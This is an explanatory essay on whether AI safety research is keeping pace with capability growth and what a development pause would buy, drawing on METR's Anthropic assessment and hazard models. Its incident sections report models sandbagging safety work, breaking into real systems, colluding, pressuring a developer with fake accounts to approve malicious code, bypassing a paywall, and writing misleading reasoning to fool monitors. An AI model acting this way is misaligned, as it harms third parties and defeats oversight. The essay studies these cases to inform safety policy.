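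Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the middle group. AI could do this part first, and much of that work could help people judge the rest. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how training carries over from easy tasks to hard ones, or on how well people can supervise an expert when another AI helps them. Carlsmith suspects that such help has limits, and finds it hard to imagine average online workers using it to judge new research in string theory.

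*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work somewhat differently. Empirical work means designing and running experiments. Conceptual work means understanding what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data. Cotton-Barratt compares the difference between empirical and direct work to the difference between science and engineering.

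By this division, people in the August study did the conceptual work, choosing what to measure, before automating the empirical work. Agents will pursue whatever measure they are given, and Cotton-Barratt warns that optimising a poor one could produce a worse system than following the researchers' best guess about how to train it. Direct work might make one generation of AI entirely safe, but without better concepts it would be hard to know whether the same methods would work on the next. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI that could do conceptual work well would more or less finish automating safety research, since it could also prepare the automation of the other two kinds of work.

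All this assumes that the AI is trying to help. A scheming model could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. Carlsmith sees three possible ways to deal with scheming. It might not arise in the models researchers want to use, researchers might detect and prevent it, or, failing that, they might try to get good research out of a model they know is working against them. Carlsmith finds the last option "quite scary", because researchers would have no reason to trust the AI and would have to rely on judging its work.

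### Why capability research may gain more

Capability researchers can usually test an idea quickly by training a model and running a benchmark, which makes their work well suited to automation. Safety researchers can also work this way on known faults. In the August study, half an hour of training was enough to test an idea. But Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that seeing them reliably may take many long runs. They therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

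Suppose AI does the measurable part of research ten times as fast as people do, and the rest takes as long as before. If *m* is the measurable share of the work, the research takes (1 – *m*) + *m*/10 of its former time. With invented shares of 80% for capability research and 50% for safety research, capability research would take 28% of its former time and safety research 55%. If building a dangerous system would have taken four years and the safety work six, they would now take about 1.1 years and 3.3 years. The safety work would finish much sooner than before, but still more than two years after the dangerous system was built.

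Because AI needs much the same skills for both kinds of research, Cotton-Barratt sees little need for safety researchers to speed up the automation of empirical alignment work, and thinks they would do better to prepare good measures for AI agents to work on. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that the bottleneck is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing the tests.

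Frmsaul believes that AI companies are concentrating on automating measurable capability tasks, and wants the safety community to build a large public benchmark for safety research. Companies could then compete to build the best automated safety researcher. This might make more of safety work measurable, but some questions are hard to measure, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models.

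Capability research also includes work that people find hard to judge. Carlsmith notes that this could slow its automation too, and that companies in many industries will pay for AI they can trust with such work. Improvements that make AI more trustworthy for this work would also help safety researchers. But they may arrive too late if AI automates capability research before the other sciences, since most of the time for safety work would already have passed.

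### When to stop and use the help

If stronger models make better researchers, a company that can pause only briefly has a reason to wait until late in development. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes such a plan in case governments fail to agree on a global pause. The most careful companies would continue development until they were very close to superintelligence. They would then pause for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasted, perhaps two months or six, and use the most advanced AI available for alignment research. Alexander calls this plan dangerous and would prefer a global pause, but wants companies to be ready to carry out the plan if needed.

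Safety research may progress fastest in the last months before superintelligence, but that is also when it is most dangerous to trust the AI doing the work. A model slightly weaker than its overseers may be slow and make mistakes they can find. If the model is much stronger than they are, it may do years of research in weeks and leave them unable to tell whether it is right. The best time to stop making models more capable is therefore some time before people lose the ability to check the results, even if a later model would work faster.

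Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the research. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible and expects many years of slower development to be necessary. As a much smaller first step, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this inadequate.

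Existing models would still be available if developers stopped building stronger ones. In the calculation above, the AI that cut the safety work from six years to 3.3 could still do so during a halt to capability research. The agents in the August study were already useful for work that people can measure. For such work, the need for more capable models is no longer a strong argument against a halt. The argument is stronger for conceptual work, which present models do less reliably, but only if people could recognise good conceptual work when a stronger model produced it.

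## The evidence on whether safety is keeping pace

Premise 2 is a claim about the future, so today's measurements can't prove it. But if safety research is falling behind, developers should already be building stronger models faster than before, and those models should be misbehaving in ways that nobody prevented. Both happened in 2026, though the faster progress is much easier to measure than the misbehavior.

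### How fast capabilities are growing

The most detailed measurement covers a single company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as a coding problem that comes with tests, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

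The main public evidence is the combined benchmark score that Anthropic calculates for its models, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that the score rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

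Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR did not test these models, but it saw their scores and the dates on which most Anthropic employees could start using them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

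The figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic may also have had a slow spell before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. The METR team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3.

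Other measurements suggest that AI progress is accelerating. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

But the tests are running out of tasks that the best models can't do. METR also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR estimated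 Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly every task in the test.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve the speed-up by expanding its training runs faster. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

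In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That seems hard to square with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who did not work on the assessment, shows how both could be true:

1. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve by more than a factor of two to double the total. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.
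2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each. If computing power grows no faster than before, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is about 10.

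The second step relies on a very simple model, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Still, the calculation shows that when progress doubles, the way researchers work may have changed much more. Safety researchers at Anthropic may have gained as much from the same tools. METR's estimate covers only capabilities, so it doesn't show whether safety research has sped up by more or less.

### What Anthropic redacted

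Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods, forecasts for future models, and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

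This reason is plausible, and someone who wants to slow the race should have some sympathy with it, since a list of the methods that doubled one company's progress would help its rivals do the same. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. They have some grounds to do so, because METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models and kept sole control over its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work.

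The episode also shows how far public information can lag behind what a company knows. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

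Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of two as a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

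### Whether models behave better as they improve

Boaz Barak makes the hopeful case in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. The graphs are "fake" because they show Barak's intuitions rather than data. Barak thinks more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, such as how closely they follow the developer's written specification. If that is right, the problem is not getting worse with each generation, although some critics expected it to.

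Barak also sees good news in how companies supervise their models. Alignment could have stopped improving once models produced more work than people can reliably check, as they now do. Barak says it kept improving because models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so companies could use some models to monitor others. If models did begin to scheme, Barak warns, it would be hard even to measure their alignment, because they already know a good deal about their situation.

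But Barak thinks alignment has improved too slowly for the higher stakes that come with more capable models. Developers have not fully solved dishonesty, reward hacking or vulnerability to deliberate attacks, and they still need to learn how to align large groups of agents. Barak also rejects the idea that today's models are aligned well enough to finish the work of alignment themselves.

Developers publish some rates of misbehaviour in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. A single rate cannot show a trend. To measure one, developers would have to give the same test to successive generations of models, and the test would have to stay hard enough that later models might still cheat. Outside testers had only begun to plan for this at the start of 2026. In a progress report, METR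 (2025) listed systematically tracking unintended model behaviour over time among the work it hoped to begin that year.

### The incidents of 2026

The main evidence against the hopeful view is the incidents in which models broke into real computer systems. The attack on Hugging Face in July was the first to become public. Amodei says some of OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

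This incident weakens Barak's argument but does not refute it. The agents cooperated in doing something nobody wanted, which is the kind of collusion Barak had not seen in early 2026. But his hope depends on whether a model assigned to monitor other models will report them honestly, and these agents were instead working together on a shared task.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents of its own on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test and Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had given it real access.

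Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real rather than simulated, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no sign that they had tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

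The UK AI Security Institute reported a case in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

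All of these models either lacked some of the safeguards that released products have or had been invited to attack something in a test. As far as the public account shows, neither was true in a smaller incident. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got round a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. Bot Mutiny reports that it took only aggregate figures, not voters' records. The harm was trivial, but the model had again done something it shouldn't to finish a task.

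### How often it happens

TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved only six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. In the British tests, however, Mythos 5 went too far in about one run in five.

The two rates differ so much partly because the models had different opportunities to attack real systems. Mythos 5 had a working internet connection in the British tests. Anthropic's search covered runs in which Claude could have got online, and if it rarely did, it had few chances to attack anything real. The rates also come from different models. Neither rate predicts how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, where it usually has internet access but nobody has told it to break into a network.

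Reported incidents are also a biased sample of what models do. They can make models seem worse than they are, because newspapers report break-ins and ignore uneventful runs, or better, because investigators may miss some incidents. Anthropic tried to correct for both biases by widening its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

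That is fairly reassuring about break-ins through an open internet connection, which Anthropic was looking for, but less so about other misconduct. Anthropic also relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of Claude models. In a three-week search, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny.

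Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, which might mean that safety work was catching up. The other is that newer models are better at noticing tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, testers will observe a rate of 20%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises three tests in four, they will observe 5%. The measured rate has fallen by three quarters, but the successor behaves no better in real use. To distinguish a real improvement from better test recognition, testers need to know how often each model recognises a test, and a capable model may not reveal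 this.

### Money, computing power and testers

The share of their resources that companies devote to safety is another sign of whether it is keeping pace. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and telling the public about them. That fraction could be a tenth or a half. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic has itself proposed that the public be able to track this division.

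Changes in staffing are also hard to interpret. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had dismantled its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. In 2024, OpenAI also closed the team that was meant to build an automated alignment researcher. But a company can close a team without doing less safety work, because the team's members may continue their work elsewhere in the company.

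The evidence is clearer that outside testers are short of time and money. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Harder tests also cost more to build. The head of the testing company EquiStamp said that a realistic test of whether models can exploit unknown software flaws would require buying such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

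Even METR's assessment of Anthropic was small, although Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented". The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for a little over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work.

Testers also depend on the companies they test for access, which the companies grant voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". METR noted that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. The terms seem to be improving. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. Anthropic has since promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that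 of its employees.

Outside checks have already exposed weak arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's conclusion was right this time, but weak arguments will lead to wrong conclusions more often as models approach dangerous levels.

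More testing just before release would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, because most of them happened during tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a clever, misaligned model will do harm during training or internal testing, before its release. He and some other evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training.

### What people inside the companies think

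Employees can see models and data that outsiders cannot. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies described models far more powerful than the public ones. They said these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

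Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the sources report that the most advanced internal models now sometimes leave out their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is checking. If this is common, it undermines the monitoring that Barak considered the best news in AI safety.

Named employees have made similar, though less detailed, statements. In September Evan Hubinger wrote that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He had also written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A researcher named Marks said that there was still no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees were more worried, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety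 standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained new safety measures for a forthcoming model in August by saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

These opinions deserve some weight but have limits. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, and "many employees" could be a small share of two large companies. Outsiders can't check what the anonymous sources said about the internal models. Critics have also accused company leaders of exaggerating the dangers of AI to make their products seem powerful. But most employees have a financial reason to want their company to release its models, and these employees were arguing against it.

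The companies did not deny the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Measuring both on one scale

None of these figures directly compares safety with capability. METR can say that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, but no index measures, on the same scale, how capable a model researchers can control. A falling rate of misbehaviour would not by itself show that safety is keeping pace, because the same behaviour does more harm when the model is more capable and more widely used.

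When Barak says that alignment is improving but not fast enough, he means that models can misbehave less often and still do more harm in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and its successor in one out of 4,000. If people give the successor ten times as many tasks, and each harmful act does three times as much damage, the total harm is 7.5 times as great. This calculation doesn't work for the severe cases on which the argument for a halt depends, because nobody can estimate the damage from a model's first attempt to escape human control by averaging over small incidents.

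Dates are easier to compare. Safety keeps pace if developers know how to prevent a fault by the time they build a model in which it is dangerous. By that standard, safety work was late for two faults, motivated reasoning and harmful pursuit of narrow tasks. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, so it knew about them before the incidents became public. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January, and months later Mythos 5, a more capable model, was still taking harmful actions to complete a test.

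METR and Anthropic agree that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, so the delay in safety research was survivable. It may also have been short. If better training explains why the models after Mythos 5 behaved well, Anthropic needed only a few months to make progress on faults that had persisted through several generations. If those models had instead learned to recognise tests, the faults remain in more capable systems and are now harder to detect.

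## How much safety a pause would buy

In 2026 safety work was running months rather than decades late, so an obvious remedy is to give researchers more months. How much a pause would help depends on where the danger comes from and how much researchers would learn during it.

### State risk and step risk

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, so it grows with the time spent there. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and it generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

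AI carries both state risk and step risk. The state risk comes from running a model, which has new chances to act against people's intentions each month it is in use. Each time a company trains a stronger model, it also takes a step risk, because nobody knows how the new model will behave.

Slowing down adds to the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running the models carries a hazard of 0.01 a month and that the steps up to some final level carry a combined hazard of 0.2. If development takes 20 months, the total is 0.4. At half the speed it takes 40 months and the total is 0.6, because the company takes the same steps but runs dangerous models for twice as long. Slowing down lowers the total only if researchers use the extra time to reduce the danger. If they halve both hazards throughout, the total is 0.3.

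### A formula for the hazard

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, puts both risks into one formula:

hazard = [*h(F)* + *k(F)* × pace of *F*] × e^(–*S*)

- *F* is the capability of the best model. It runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work.
- *h(F)* is the state risk, the hazard per month of having a model of capability *F*.
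- *k(F)* is the step risk, the hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the pace, the capability gained per month, turns it into a hazard per month.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, measured by how much protection it gives. The hazard halves whenever *S* rises by about 0.69.

A complete stop eliminates the step risk while it lasts, but the state risk of the existing model remains. Safety knowledge reduces both risks in the same proportion and keeps protecting people from every later model.

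Gan defines a catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control. Its probability is 1 – e^(–*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard, or the hazard added up over time. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%.

Gan then applies the formula to a scenario. At full speed, AI goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. It uses half of this power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Progress is slow at first and very fast at the end because better models speed up the research, so about three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

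### A 12-month pause

Suppose the laboratory pauses for a year at the start, while its safety researchers carry on as usual:

1. Without a pause, the cumulative hazard is 1.386, which is a 75% chance of catastrophe.
2. Each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. After 12 months, about 35.6% of it is left.
3. The laboratory then develops AI exactly as it would have done a year earlier. The hazard on this path is 1.386 × 0.356, or 0.493.
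4. The year of waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous.
5. The new total is about 0.51, which is a 40% chance of catastrophe.

However, Gan chose the 8.3% to produce the 40%. Both the 75% and the 40% come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, which gives them only "for the sake of example". The 40% was a guess at the risk if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would also reduce the risk to 40%, then worked out how productive safety research would have to be for that to happen. The calculation is therefore no evidence that a pause would reduce the risk at all.

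It does show how much depends on the productivity of the research. Putting other values into the same formula, and keeping the risk without a pause at 75%, gives these results:

| Productivity of safety research | Later hazard removed per month | Cumulative hazard with the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.41 | 76% |
| Half the fitted value | 4.2% | 0.85 | 57% |
| The fitted value | 8.3% | 0.51 | 40% |
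| Twice the fitted value | 15.8% | 0.19 | 17% |

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of losing control of advanced AI. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents corrected faults in small models, but a method that closes 80% of the gap on a test of deception does not remove 80% of the chance of losing control.

What the laboratory does during the pause also matters. If it moves the computing power from capability research to safety research, Gan estimates that knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast and the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%. If it gives all its computing power to customers, knowledge still grows at half the usual speed, because researchers learn something from models in use. The chance of catastrophe is then 57%.

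### Promising both safety and speed

A government could limit both the danger and the delay by setting a risk ceiling, the highest hazard allowed in any month, and a deadline, the longest that any level of capability may be delayed. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up, and the ceiling at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

Some results about these promises hold whatever the true numbers are. A strict ceiling requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge by the time the final model arrives, and researchers can produce that knowledge only so fast. If they cannot produce enough before the deadline, no rule for scheduling pauses can keep both promises.

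In Gan's scenario the calculation runs as follows:

1. With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, people would lose control after about 11 days on average.
2. This is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. The fastest way to learn is to spend all computing power on safety research. This is 20 times the usual amount but only about 2.7 times as fast, because each extra chip adds less than the one before.
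4. At the fitted productivity, one halving then takes just over 2.9 months, and the whole task takes 17.2 months.
5. The laboratory has 30 months, made up of 18 months of normal development and a 12-month delay. It can therefore succeed only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, as productive as the fitted value.

A value of 0.57 means that researchers with the usual 5% of computing power remove nearly 5% of the later hazard every month. Below that, the government has to loosen the ceiling, extend the deadline or find a better way to do safety research. If it can't show that researchers are likely to work this fast, it has no basis for promising to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The true minimum is higher than 0.57, because this calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model.

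A ceiling on the monthly hazard can also leave the total risk high. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time if research goes well, but if research goes badly, the laboratory has to spend much longer just below it. When Gan set productivity at a quarter of the fitted value and held the full-speed risk at 75%, the ceiling delayed development by 52 months and raised the risk to 95%.

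### Learning first

Gan also looks for a policy that can fulfill both promises. Under this policy, the laboratory spends all its computing power on safety research for the first 12 months and develops nothing stronger. It then follows its original development path exactly one year late.

This works because computing power keeps growing. After a year the laboratory has four times as much, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%. The remaining 87.5% goes to safety research for another 18 months.

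The policy's two guarantees hold if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The chance of catastrophe is about 8% at 0.69 times the fitted value and 2% at the fitted value itself. Nobody knows whether any policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value.

As a result, the laboratory's customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had. The five-year loss is this small because the services become much better and more plentiful later. That might not help a company that had to survive 30 months without revenue.

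A government with better evidence could choose a policy that loses less value. If it knew that productivity was at least the fitted value, the laboratory could learn for 7.5 months and then give 39% of its computing power to customers during development. This would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, though still about half of the value over the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would be about 8%. Evidence about safety research is therefore valuable because it lets a government get the same guarantee with a much shorter interruption.

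All this assumes that what researchers learn from the first model still works on the last. If half of that knowledge becomes useless, learning first would require research to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value. One reason to take this case seriously is that Bowkis and colleagues warn about methods that work only on models with obvious faults.

### If the danger is smaller

Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave outcomes of this kind a 5 to 10% chance.

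If the 12-month pause reduces hazard in the same proportion as before, it lowers a 25% risk to about 10%, a 10% risk to about 4%, and a 5% risk to about 2%. The same pause prevents less harm when the starting risk is lower, so the case for it is weaker.

When Gan reran the scenario with risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the productivity needed for the two promises stayed at 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan also tightened the ceiling each time, down to 0.0018 a month for a 5% risk. If a government kept the original ceiling and the risk at full speed were 10%, the same formula would lower the first threshold from 0.57 to about 0.21. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can therefore accept Gan's reasoning and still conclude that an ordinary ceiling would require little delay.

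### When to pause

An early pause protects people during more of the development that follows, but a late pause lets researchers use better AI to work on the models that matter most.

In Gan's model, another month of pause is worthwhile if the research done that month prevents more hazard than the present AI creates in that time. The hazard prevented is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, multiplied by the hazard still ahead. At the start of the scenario, this benefit is large because nearly all the danger is still to come, and the present AI adds very little hazard. By month 16 of the 18, waiting does more harm than good if safety research continues at its usual rate, because the existing AI is already very dangerous and little later hazard is left to prevent.

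The AI Futures Project instead wants most of the slowdown to come late, when going too fast is riskiest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also expects a "safety windfall" once the dangerous system exists, because researchers could then examine the real system, test how it fails and use it to speed up their work. In Bostrom's model, safety progress is very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then gradually becomes very slow. The best policy is often to reach the dangerous system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years.

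Gan tested how much these reasons for waiting matter. The laboratory again pauses for 12 months and moves its capability research budget into safety research, and the risk without a pause is 75%:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk after pausing at once | Risk after pausing in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
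| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if later research is much more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, pausing at once is only three percentage points worse than waiting, or about six if development takes 36 months instead of 18. By these figures, a government unsure of the best moment does better to pause too early than too late, especially when most of the danger falls in the last few months. If it planned to stop in month 15 and misjudged the model's progress by a few weeks, it could miss much of the benefit.

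A government with a risk ceiling has another reason not to wait, because a late pause can't undo an earlier breach. A 12-month pause may also be too short. In the last case in the table, a pause at the start would have to last 35.5 months to keep the rest of development under Gan's original ceiling.

Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about how dangerous a finished system is while it sits in the laboratory. In Bostrom's basic model, the danger comes when developers launch the system, so they can study it beforehand without much risk. When Bostrom doubled the ordinary death rate during the wait to allow for the dangers of nearly finished AI, the best pause became only modestly shorter. In Gan's scenario, the final model still has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month after the safety work done at full speed, so keeping it running for a month would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe.

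Which view is closer to the truth depends on how well a laboratory can contain an unreleased system. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against Bostrom's assumption, since most happened during tests, before release. A pause just short of the dangerous level would keep many of the benefits Bostrom describes without relying on containment, but developers would have to know where that level was.

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to base the length of the pause on test results. Bostrom compared a fixed pause with a policy of launching early if a system keeps passing safety tests and waiting if it keeps failing. The test-based policy did better, even with crude tests that could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The advantage disappears if the system can recognise the tests, or if its developers launch it regardless of the results.

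### The jump afterwards

Critics fear that AI would leap forward when a pause ended. Chips and methods would have kept improving in the meantime, and developers could then use all the improvements at once. Bostrom calls this a compute or algorithm "overhang". People would have less time to react to each new model than if development had never stopped, and no experience of living with the weaker models in between. In the extreme case, the pause would last until anyone could build dangerous AI on a home computer.

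The first part of this fear is well founded. Gan calculates that if a laboratory stops for 12 months at the start and then spends its usual share of computing power on capability research, it reaches the final level only 5.2 months late. With four times the computing power, it makes up more than half the lost time.

It is less clear whether this makes the world more dangerous. Gan considers a pause in which safety researchers learn nothing. The year of waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the laboratory then passes through the most dangerous levels faster, which removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk, because the waiting adds more hazard than the faster passage removes.

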